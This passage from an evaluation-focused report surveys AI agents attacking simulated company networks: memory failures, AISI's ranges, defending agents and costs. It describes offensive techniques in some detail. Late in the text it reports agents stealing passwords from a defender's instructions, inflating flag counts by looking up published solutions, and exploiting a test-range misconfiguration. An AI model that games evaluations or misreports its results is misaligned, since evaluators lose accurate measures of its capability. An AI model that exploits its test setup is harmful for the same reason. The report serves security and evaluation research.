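The attack itself adds more text. If the agent takes 300 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript grows by 300,000 tokens, to 500,000. The model processes the whole transcript again before each action, for a total of about 105 million tokens over the run. The estimate of 4,000 tokens per host may also be too low, since one command in Singer and colleagues' tests returned more than 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens.

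A model can also overlook text that fits in its context window. The account name and password in the fictional company's old configuration file might take up 20 tokens, one ten-thousandth of the output from 50 hosts. Zhao's small models made more mistakes in arithmetic when the prompt was only 144 tokens longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models made more mistakes after text that contained their own errors. Neither study used network data, so the effects may be larger or smaller in an attack, but the results suggest that accuracy can fall long before the context window is full.

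### What agents keep and what they lose

Most agents therefore keep something shorter than the full transcript, or keep it alongside the transcript.

| Method | What the model receives | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every command and its output | Nothing until the window is full, but small facts are hard to find |
| Running summary | A short account that a model rewrites as the attack goes on | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
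| Task tree | Tasks and subtasks, with findings attached to them | Facts that do not belong to any task |
| Structured record | Hosts, accounts, passwords and connections in fixed fields | Anything that has no field |
| Shared memory | A store that several agents or modules can read and add to | Facts that no agent stored or looked up |

These losses could happen if, for example, the agent reads the old configuration file before it discovers the file server. A summary might include only the fact that the web server has an outdated configuration file. A task tree might put the password under "investigate the web server", and the agent might stop looking there once it marks that task as finished. A structured record would keep the password but might have no field for the file's comment about what the account was for.

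Summaries and task trees both helped early agents. According to netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4-Turbo almost matched a professional tester on a set of single Linux machines, partly because the model periodically summarised the state of the attack. PentestGPT, which used a task tree to guide a human tester, placed 24th of 248 teams in a hacking competition.

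*Autonomous Adversary* describes a more elaborate structured record. In each of several rounds of reconnaissance, a model draws a graph of the hosts, accounts, credentials and connections, and labels each item as observed or inferred. A program merges the graphs so that each host has a single entry. If two rounds give different levels of confidence in the same item, the program keeps the higher one. A password marked as certain in an early round would therefore stay marked as certain even if evidence from a later round made it doubtful. Attack graphs have a similar weakness when they are built on the assumption that attackers keep whatever they gain.

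### Adding memory to older agents

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tried to measure the effect of memory. They added five functions to AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, three agents that are each made of several cooperating modules. Shared memory keeps the results of earlier tasks, and messaging passes one module's output to the next. Tool checks stop the agent from running unnecessary commands, adaptive planning revises the plan after a failure, and real-time monitoring lets the agent react to changes on the network. The table gives the share of subtasks each agent completed without the additions, and the gain from each addition in percentage points.

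| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without additions | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messaging | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Tool checks | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning gave the largest gain for two of the three agents, and messaging gave more than shared memory for all of them. But each column adds up to exactly 100%, which would be a strange coincidence if the gains came from separate experiments, because the benefits of such additions usually overlap. For example, if an agent repeats a scan because one module does not know what another has found, either shared memory or messaging could prevent it, so the gain from adding both would be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The figures look more like a division of each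 agent's failures among five causes than like independent measurements, so they are weak evidence for the size of any one effect.

GPT-4 and Claude, each working as a single model, completed 72.7% and 64.6% of the subtasks, more than any of the three modular agents without additions. Huang and colleagues found that single models generally kept track of context better. Dividing an agent into modules keeps each prompt short, but information can be lost whenever one module hands over to another. The comparison is loose, though, because people helped some systems more than others.

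Huang and colleagues also sorted the recurring failures by cause. Agents often repeated commands they had already completed, and the researchers attributed 68% of this looping to prompts that did not say when to stop, 22% to missing memory between modules, and 10% to a tendency to repeat safe steps. Memory mattered more when agents missed hints or failed to cover part of a task. Half of those failures came from information buried in long prompts, 30% from a tendency to answer regardless, 12% from a lack of checks on the environment, and 8% from gaps in the model's knowledge. Unclear prompts were the main cause of invented or badly formed commands, at 57%.

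A log does not record why a model chose a command, so these exact percentages depend on judgement. Most of the targets were single practice machines. An agent that loses track of one machine would probably do worse on 50 machines, but the study did not test that.

### A planner with a task tree

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an agent's memory on several hosts at once. Their agent, Cochise, attacked a public practice network called Game of Active Directory, which has five Windows servers in three domains. A domain is a group of accounts and computers that an organisation manages together. The agent started on a Linux machine inside the network with a list of possible usernames but no passwords.

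Cochise divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a task tree with the findings so far, chooses the next task and writes a short description of it. The executor tries to carry out the task in up to ten rounds of commands. It then reports back, and the system deletes the executor's memory. The planner reads the report and the commands, updates the tree and starts a new executor. Anything needed for later tasks must therefore be in the tree.

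The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, and a combination of o1 as planner and GPT-4o as executor. Each had six two-hour runs. The o1 combination compromised one to three accounts per run, for a total of 11 compromises of five different accounts. netidee reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did far better than standard ones.

That success also depended on the model that updated the task tree. When the researchers used GPT-4o to update it, the agent could no longer complete attacks with several steps. The tree had the same format, but the weaker model could not keep it useful. Deciding which discoveries to record and what they make possible is a large part of finding an attack path.

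Cochise also lost information in ways that a stronger planner might not have fixed. In one pattern, an executor captured a password hash, a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can try to crack. The planner recorded the hash and told a new executor to crack it, but left the hash out of the instructions. The new executor then searched its own disk for a copy or tried to capture the hash again. Each new executor also had to work out how to use tools that an earlier one had already learned.

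In other failures, the agent had a record of its alternatives but acted as if it had forgotten them. In every run, the planner assigned essentially the same task, such as trying to crack a strong password, more than five times in a row at least once. The runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads that the agent had noted but not pursued. The agent also had trouble with execution, and about 36% of its commands were invalid, many because of wrong options or badly formatted hashes.

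Cochise could notice some of the weak signals that a signature scanner would miss. It found an employee's password in a script on a shared drive every time it analysed the script. But when a message between two employees only hinted at a password, it recognised their names and did not match them to their accounts or try the hinted word as a password. In a replication report with the same title, Happe and Cito (2026) list other near misses, including agents that retrieved account descriptions containing passwords without noticing them. The missed clues were all in text the agent had just retrieved, so a longer memory would not have helped.

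Newer models have done much better. *Cochise*, the 2026 paper on a later version of the agent, reports five runs each with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of its five runs. This version of the agent adds a store of findings and compromised accounts that both the planner and the executor can update.

Opus 4.7 compromised about 38 accounts per hour and Gemini 3 Flash about 16, compared with roughly one per hour for the o1 combination. The increase exaggerates the improvement in finding paths, because an attacker who takes over a domain controller can copy the credentials of many accounts at once. Both the models and the agent's software had changed, so it is unclear how much the new store contributed. In pilot runs, a simpler agent with no separate planner broke into some hosts but did not carry out a longer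 attack. That could be because it had no lasting plan, but the researchers tried it with only one model.

Discarding the executor's memory when a task ends also helps by removing mistakes, such as a misread result or a bad guess about a command, unless they got into the report. These mistakes would stay in the memory of an agent that keeps everything.

### Lateral movement with and without a plan

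*Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026), a Canadian study, varied how much of the plan the model had to make for itself. The researchers built a Windows network with no active defender and designed two scenarios. In Scenario 1, the agent starts on an employee's workstation and must obtain an administrator's credentials, then use them to read a protected file on another host. Scenario 2 is longer, running from a server through a workstation to a domain controller. The agent must find a locked archive, recover its password and reuse that password elsewhere.

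Each model worked in three modes. With an expert's plan, it received an ordered list of nine or ten tasks and a test for each. With its own plan, it received the objective and some background, and wrote the list itself. In autonomous mode, it received only the objective and what it could see from its starting point, and built the network graph described above. After each task, another instance of the same model judged whether it had succeeded, and the agent added the verified results to its memory. For the best run in each setting, the table shows the number of tasks completed out of the total in the plan.

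| Model | Scenario 1: expert's plan | Scenario 1: own plan | Scenario 1: autonomous | Scenario 2: expert's plan | Scenario 2: own plan | Scenario 2: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

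The fractions are hard to compare because the models wrote their own task lists in two of the modes. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks in autonomous mode but did not reach the protected file. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 with its own plan. It failed only to obtain the administrator's credentials, then found another way to read the file.

The columns for the expert's plan are easier to interpret because every model had the same list. Three models completed all nine tasks in Scenario 1, so they could carry out and keep track of an attack of that length when an expert had planned it. Planning was not the only obstacle, however, since no model completed more than six of the ten tasks in Scenario 2, even with a plan.

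The paper attributes some of the failures to poor memory, because agents repeated steps and did not reliably reuse earlier results. But its most detailed example suggests a different problem, in which the agent received the judge's verdict and still acted on an assumption that contradicted it. Sonnet 4.5 used 133,000 tokens over 29 minutes searching for credentials without success, and the judge marked the task as failed. The agent carried on as if it had the access it needed, and tried an earlier administrator password on a new host, where it did not work.

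### Diagnosing the failures

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, September 2026) examined the logs from these scenarios more systematically. For each model, scenario and mode, the researchers chose the run with the most verified progress. Five other language models then read the complete log, and each picked the main obstacle to the agent's progress. The researchers took the most common answer as the diagnosis, which gave 23 diagnoses for the four models in the table above. The counts below are tallied from the paper's results.

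| Main problem | What it covers | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Missing steps, wrong order, or a plan built on unchecked assumptions | 11 | 48% |
| Execution | A workable plan with wrong commands, tools or accounts | 6 | 26% |
| Recovery | Failing to change approach after clear evidence of failure | 2 | 9% |
| Tracking the state | Wrong beliefs about what had worked or what the agent had gained | 0 | 0% |
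| Tie between two problems | Planning tied with execution (two runs), recovery (one) or the scaffold (one) | 4 | 17% |

Planning came first or joint first in 15 of the 23 runs. Because the categories overlap, the table is only weak evidence that misread results and lost facts were never the main problem. For example, an agent that believes it has a password it never obtained is wrong about what it has gained, and its plan also depends on an unchecked assumption. The judges could have reported this mistake under either heading.

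The judges' more detailed notes suggest that this happened often. Across all six models, the judges mentioned unsupported assumptions in 88 of 145 judgements (61%) and missing or unverified prerequisites in half. Agents repeatedly assumed that one account's credentials would work for another, then changed tools or wording and tried again without checking the assumption. In the four-model group, the judges saw no meaningful change of approach in 92 of 115 judgements, so weak recovery was much more common than the two runs in the table suggest.

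In 124 of the 145 judgements, the judges said that the result checker or another part of the scaffold had contributed to the problem. In some runs, the checker accepted the creation of a file or process as proof that an attack had worked. The checker used the same model as the agent, so some of these scaffold failures were also cases of the model misreading evidence. In a separate check, another model rated the explanations for successful steps as less cautious than those for failed steps (0.70 against 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1).

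Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best runs, including some that reached their goal after wasting time or tokens, so the percentages are not failure rates. Weaker runs might have failed more often because the model lost track of facts. All five judges were language models, and at least four agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs. The diagnoses are reasonable evidence that planning problems and unchecked assumptions hold good runs back, but much weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

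The scenarios were also small compared with a network of 50 hosts. The researchers used 45,000 tokens as a reference size for each model call, enough for the output of about 11 hosts at 4,000 tokens each. Scenario 2's path crosses only a few hosts, so an agent could do well with a short record of the relevant facts. An agent may lose facts more often when most of its record concerns hosts off the path.

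### Forgetting and failures that resemble it

A memory failure is one in which the agent lost a fact before needing it and would have succeeded if it had still had the fact. Only some of the failures in these experiments fit this definition.

| What happened | Did the agent have the fact when it needed it? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cochise's executor searched for a hash that the planner had recorded | No, the planner left it out | Memory |
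| Each new executor relearned how to use the same tools | No, the system had deleted it | Memory |
| Cochise read account descriptions without noticing the passwords | Yes | Noticing |
| Cochise did not link a password hint to an account | Yes | Connecting |
| Cochise repeated one task while others waited in its tree | Yes | Planning |
| Sonnet 4.5 acted as if a failed search had succeeded | Yes, the judge had reported the failure | Unchecked assumption |
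| Models using Incalmo did not scan again from inside Enterprise B | No, they had never collected it | Exploration |

The clear memory failures occurred when one part of an agent handed a task to another, not when the context window filled up. They are also the easiest to fix, since ordinary software could attach every known credential to each new task. Tung and colleagues also attributed the failures of Cochise and OpenHands on a larger network to poor judgement rather than memory.

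Memory still matters. Models using Incalmo did worse when Singer and colleagues removed their access to its stored state and attack graph at the same time. A good record can also make up for poor reasoning, for example by listing every account that a new password might open.

Researchers could settle many of the unclear cases with logs they already have. Cochise's logs contain the exact text of every prompt, so researchers can check whether a fact the agent seemed to miss was in the prompt when it failed. They could then restart the attack from that point and restate the fact in one line. If the agent succeeded much more often than in restarts without the extra line, it had lost the fact or overlooked it in a long prompt. If it failed just as often, a larger context window would be unlikely to help.

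## Frontier models in evaluators' simulated company networks

Most of the agents in the memory experiments ran on models from 2025, and few finished a long attack. Newer models began to finish long attacks in 2026. The best record of this comes from AISI, which has tested successive models on the same simulated company networks and has also had models look for misconfigurations in its own cloud platform.

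### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. AISI builds such ranges by arranging vulnerabilities into a chain. This chain has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

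Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6, so its lead came mostly from the runs it completed. If every step were equally likely to fail, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs got further, so the hardest steps probably come later in the attack, though seven runs are weak evidence.

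Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems and did not finish, so the failure shows little about how well it could attack the industrial part.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The model's rise from 3 to 6 between versions could be luck. If two equally good versions finished 9 of 20 runs between them, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

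The technology news site The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost complete the full simulation of The Last Ones. It also reports that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, gets about as far as Opus 4.5.

### What a larger token budget buys

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one run. Suppose the budget counts the accumulated text each time the model rereads it, and the scaffold keeps that text to an average of 50,000 tokens. A budget of 2.5 million tokens then allows about 50 actions, fewer than two for each step of The Last Ones. A budget of 100 million allows about 2,000, or more than 60 per step, so the agent can search hosts that turn out to hold nothing useful and retry failed steps.

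AISI uses the 2.5 million limit for a separate set of shorter tasks, mainly to keep results comparable over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under the limit. It also solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit, so the limit rather than the model's ability had caused its failures on that task.

On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as their token use rose towards 100 million, and AISI expects that they would have gone further with more tokens. Recent models gained the most from larger token budgets, probably because extra tokens only help a model that uses them to try something new. The planner in Happe and Cito's tests of 2025 models kept returning to the same task, so with a larger budget it might have just repeated that task more often.

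Agents can also lose information during long runs. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, describe sessions of more than eight hours in which the context window nearly filled. The scaffold then summarised older messages and dropped passwords and scan results, so the agent rescanned hosts and repeated attacks it had already completed. Saving findings to a separate file for each host reduced the problem but did not remove it.

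A failure at one token budget doesn't show that a model could never find the path. When Mythos Preview stopped partway through The Last Ones, it might have needed more tokens, or it might have been stuck in a way that more tokens wouldn't fix. The May results on Cooling Tower suggest that a better version of a model can get past an obstacle that stopped the earlier one.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, without putting an attack path in it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the company's corporate, management and research parts. A forest is a self-contained directory of accounts and computers, so controlling one does not automatically give an attacker control of another. Administrators work from a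 dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the hosts.

AISI built the range with SpecterOps, the security company that develops BloodHound, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Given who designed it, the network probably had few of the paths through excessive permissions that BloodHound is made to find.

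The models started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no account in any of its domains. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator account. That hash would let them control the domain's Windows systems.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
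| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allows for The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so leaving it out does not hide a failure by the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a rare lucky run as the explanation, but they do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing this well.

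Besides running existing tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own software, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. They also "combined what they learned across systems", according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by devising and carrying out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

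### Planted and unplanted routes

An evaluator who plants an attack path has already done some of the attacker's work. In a range built from the fictional company with three servers, the evaluator would put the old configuration file on the web server because the password in it opens the file server. An agent that found the file could assume the password was useful and keep trying it until it opened something. In a real company, most forgotten passwords probably open nothing, so the agent would have to judge which ones were worth the effort.

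The designer of a planted path also chooses weaknesses that people already know how to exploit, and usually checks that each one leads to the next, so an agent can do well by recognising familiar exercises. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy instead as a test of whether models can find a path in a network whose designers had considered likely threats and reviewed the defences. Any remaining path was one these experts had missed or thought too difficult to use. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer, Constantin reports.

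Success in such a network is therefore stronger evidence than success on The Last Ones that a model can find attack paths. But a model might fail because the network contains no path, so failure is weaker evidence that it can't find them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because the Astra models reached the goal, which showed that a path existed.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost completes The Last Ones, which has a planted attack path, but it never solved Zero Energy, which has none. Being good at following a planted path evidently doesn't guarantee success without one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting a path, because Zero Energy also has stronger security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol might have seen a promising route there but been unable to exploit it.

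Even without the planted path, the stated goal was a clue, because a model that suspects a test may assume that the goal is reachable and persist for longer than an intruder would. The original research also complicates the result, since an attacker who works out a new way to defeat a protected service needs fewer small weaknesses on other hosts. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that models can find a route that nobody prepared, but weaker evidence that they do it by joining many weak signals.

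### The setup error and the missing protections

The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. The range's router was misconfigured, which let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They used these to reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over any outward-facing hosts.

This might be a modest flaw in a general measure of hacking skill, but it matters more when testing for attack paths across many hosts, because it let the models skip the stage in which an intruder gains a foothold and uses it to get further in. In the fictional company, the equivalent would be a firewall that let anyone on the internet pretend to be the file server. An intruder could then query the database without a password, and would need neither the old file nor the file-server account.

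The error is also a small example of what a good attacker looks for. Nobody planted it, but the models found it and worked out what it allowed them to do. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes made while building them, which a review of the design may miss. But an error in the test equipment is a poor substitute for the weaknesses AISI wanted to study, and the results do not show how often the models would have succeeded without it.

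AISI also turned off Windows features that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, because they did not work well inside virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, protects passwords and hashes stored on a host. Intruders often steal such credentials from one computer to reach the next, so lateral movement may have been easier than on a network with Credential Guard turned on.

The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An up-to-date scanner might have reported some of the missing patches. The attack would still not be trivial, but the network was less secure than it could have been with current updates.

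Other differences from a real company could make the test harder or easier. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services for managing accounts, no real users and little of the clutter that builds up in older networks. A cluttered network would give an agent more forgotten files and unused accounts to exploit, but also many more irrelevant findings to read. In RangeBench, every model did worse when Jiang and colleagues added hosts that were not on the attack path.

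AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The result is therefore evidence that the models can find attack paths, but not that a member of the public could get them to do so. Zorz notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have produced stronger results.

The remaining, more serious objection is that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its hosts but no staff watching for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.

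### Irregular's scenarios and real software

Irregular, the company behind *CyScenarioBench*, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. *CyScenarioBench* has ten long scenarios in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and devices, without planted flaws or set routes. The third set has shorter tasks that test individual skills.

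| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and devices, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Short tasks on network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks on evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The average is a better guide to a single attempt, because counting only the best of several attempts makes a system look more reliable, as best-of-five scoring did on MHBench. The results are good evidence that newer models complete long attacks more often. They are less direct evidence about paths across many machines, since an attack can have many stages on only a few machines.

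FrontierCyber complements Zero Energy because it also avoids planted flaws but tests individual products instead of a network. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges in the easiest group, 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard. Neither model solved any in the group rated most difficult. Irregular rated the challenges by predicting their difficulty, and the higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the predictions were only roughly right.

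GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program and wrote an exploit for it. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands on it. If the fictional company's database had this flaw, requiring a password would not protect the records. An intruder would still need to control the file server first, because the firewall blocks all other connections to the database. Such new flaws add links that no scanner or attack graph would show, but an attacker still has to find the rest of the path.

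In Irregular's tests, the model did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, but it later took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a well-protected network can still contain a badly configured router or a server without recent updates, and an attacker needs only one route through it. A challenge on a single hardened product offers fewer possible routes.

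The evasion scores hardly changed between the two models, although the other scores rose. If these results carry over to real networks, GPT-6 Astra has become much better at attacking but not much better at staying hidden. Defenders would then have a chance to detect its attacks, a chance that is missing from most simulated networks.

### Agents that defend the network

In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of defenders by having a language-model agent attack a network, first alone and then against a second agent that protected the network. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in every comparison. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own machines.

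The defending agent checks logs and traffic for signs of an intrusion. It can add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, disconnect hosts or set up decoys. Two of the networks came from MHBench, where the attacker had an hour to collect flags (marker files on the target machines). The researchers tried one defender on a single host, a separate defender on every host, and one central defender with full control of all hosts. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker on these networks, and the researchers counted the hosts that the attacker fully controlled.

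| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defence | Attacker's result with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Equifax network, 6 hosts | One host | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| Small Equifax network, 6 hosts | All hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| Enterprise A, 30 hosts | One host | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Enterprise A, 30 hosts | All hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 hosts | 6 hosts |
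| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 hosts | 11 hosts |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 16 hosts | 0 hosts |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 16 hosts | 0 hosts |

The paper's main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure seems to come from the technology company, where 6 hosts are 55% of 11. The range leaves out the weaker defences. When defenders protected one host, the attacker still took two thirds of the flags in the small network and nearly all of its usual flags in the larger one. At the technology company, defending with alias2-mini did not change the number of hosts taken.

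The paper also counts flags that the attacker never reached as successes for the defender. In Enterprise A, the attacker missed ten flags even with no defender present, because it did not discover a listening service that led to the databases. A defender on a database host that the attacker never got near therefore has a success rate of 33%, although it protected none of the 20 flags that the attacker normally took. The missed service also suggests that, in early 2026, a strong model could still overlook a link between two parts of a network.

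The scores don't measure the disruption that even the complete defences caused. In Enterprise A, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse connections before the attacker could gain a foothold, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would probably also shut out its staff and customers. The defenders also had full documentation and administrator passwords for each network, which a company might reasonably give them.

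The strongest result comes from the network of a healthcare provider and a government agency, where the attacker captured 16 hosts without a defender and none with one. The Opus 4.6 defender used its head start to remove existing malware and tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over this network, and it captured only three hosts in its first session of just over four hours. The defended runs lasted less than seven hours, so the shorter time partly explains the difference. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine by mistake, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

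The attack on the technology company is the best example in these experiments of combining small weaknesses. With no defender present, the agent found a password in a configuration file for the outer firewall. It then moved to an inner firewall, used unchanged factory passwords to enter the security monitoring system, and copied the passwords of all 22 domain accounts. It did not exploit any software vulnerabilities. The exercise's designers had planted these weaknesses, but the agent still had to find them and recognise where each one led.

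With the Opus 4.6 defender in place, the attacking agent found a path that nobody had planned. The defender changed all the domain passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The agent logged in there and searched its records, which included the commands the defender had used to change the passwords. It read a new administrator password from them and took over the domain. The attack took 12 hours instead of four, but it succeeded because the agent recognised that a log on one host contained a password that worked on others. A signature scanner run before the exercise could not have reported that password, because the defender had not created it yet.

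These experiments do not show whether defenders would have stopped the Astra models in Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, while the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after about half an hour on one CYBER RANGES network and two hours on the other. A competent defender would so have had time to act, but the technology company's defender also noticed the attack and still lost. Newer models would presumably improve both defence and attack.

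Each defended condition on CYBER RANGES was run only once, which is too few to give reliable success rates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the attacker was noisy even when told to be stealthy, and a quieter one might have done better. They think their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect intrusions.

Attackers also exploited the experiments themselves. In one run, the attacking agent found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions, which it read on a computer they shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. In another exercise, an agent reported 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. An agent that searches widely for passwords and shortcuts will also find those that evaluators left by accident, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

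### Comparing the cost with a human tester

An agent that can find an attack path may still be a poor choice if a human tester is cheaper. This was a reasonable objection to using agents on The Last Ones in April. The Decoder puts the cost of a run with 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Opus 4.6 had not finished the attack in ten attempts, which would have cost about $850 at that price. A human tester would probably have finished, and the estimated 20 hours of work would have cost $2,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

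The later figures favour the models much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay the same tester for about an hour and 40 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's $429 for just over four hours. Both models reached the goal in every completed run, so failed runs add nothing to the cost of a success. But these costs come from Zero Energy and the 20-hour estimate comes from The Last Ones, so comparing them would not give a meaningful saving. Still, it seems very unlikely that a person could break into Zero Energy in under two hours, given that experts spent five months designing, building and securing it.

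A test costs more than the model's fee. Somebody has to set up the agent, supervise it and check its findings, and an agent that works for 15 hours on a live network could damage something. A penetration tester also explains the findings to the client and suggests what to fix first. The Zero Energy prices are for models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot buy.

Cheaper models could change the comparison again. The same 100-million-token run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if a model at the lower price finished only one run in 50, each completed attack would cost about $60 on average.

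## Tests on live networks

Researchers or exercise organisers built every network tested so far. Even Zero Energy, which had no planted attack path, was built only for models to attack. An organisation's own systems contain weaknesses that nobody chose, left over from hurried changes and old compromises. Several organisations had language models test such systems in 2025 and 2026, but most of them gave the models source code to read instead of a running network to attack.

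### AISI's own cloud platform

In 2026, AISI spent two weeks testing the platform its researchers use, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the target as a separate staging copy that holds no real data. The copy had the same defences as the working platform, and weaknesses found in the copy also applied to the working platform. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a command line on a virtual machine. The goals were to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

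The team tried several models and three ways of using them.

| Method | What the model did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | Reviewed the platform's private code for security flaws | Started it quickly, then checked its reports | The most reports rated high or critical, and the most noise |
| Autonomous probing | Acted in the staging copy and tried to reach information closed to researchers | Built the automated test beforehand | Found an unknown five-step path |
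| Human direction | Proposed actions and searched in parallel | Approved each action and followed the best leads by hand | Found the same path |

The models rated the severity of their own findings. When an experienced engineer checked the reports from the source code review, many of the problems were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Some were the engineers' deliberate trade-offs. In other cases, code that the model had not looked at already blocked the attack. Only the most experienced engineers could sort these reports, so the source code review used the most staff time, even though it took the least effort to start.

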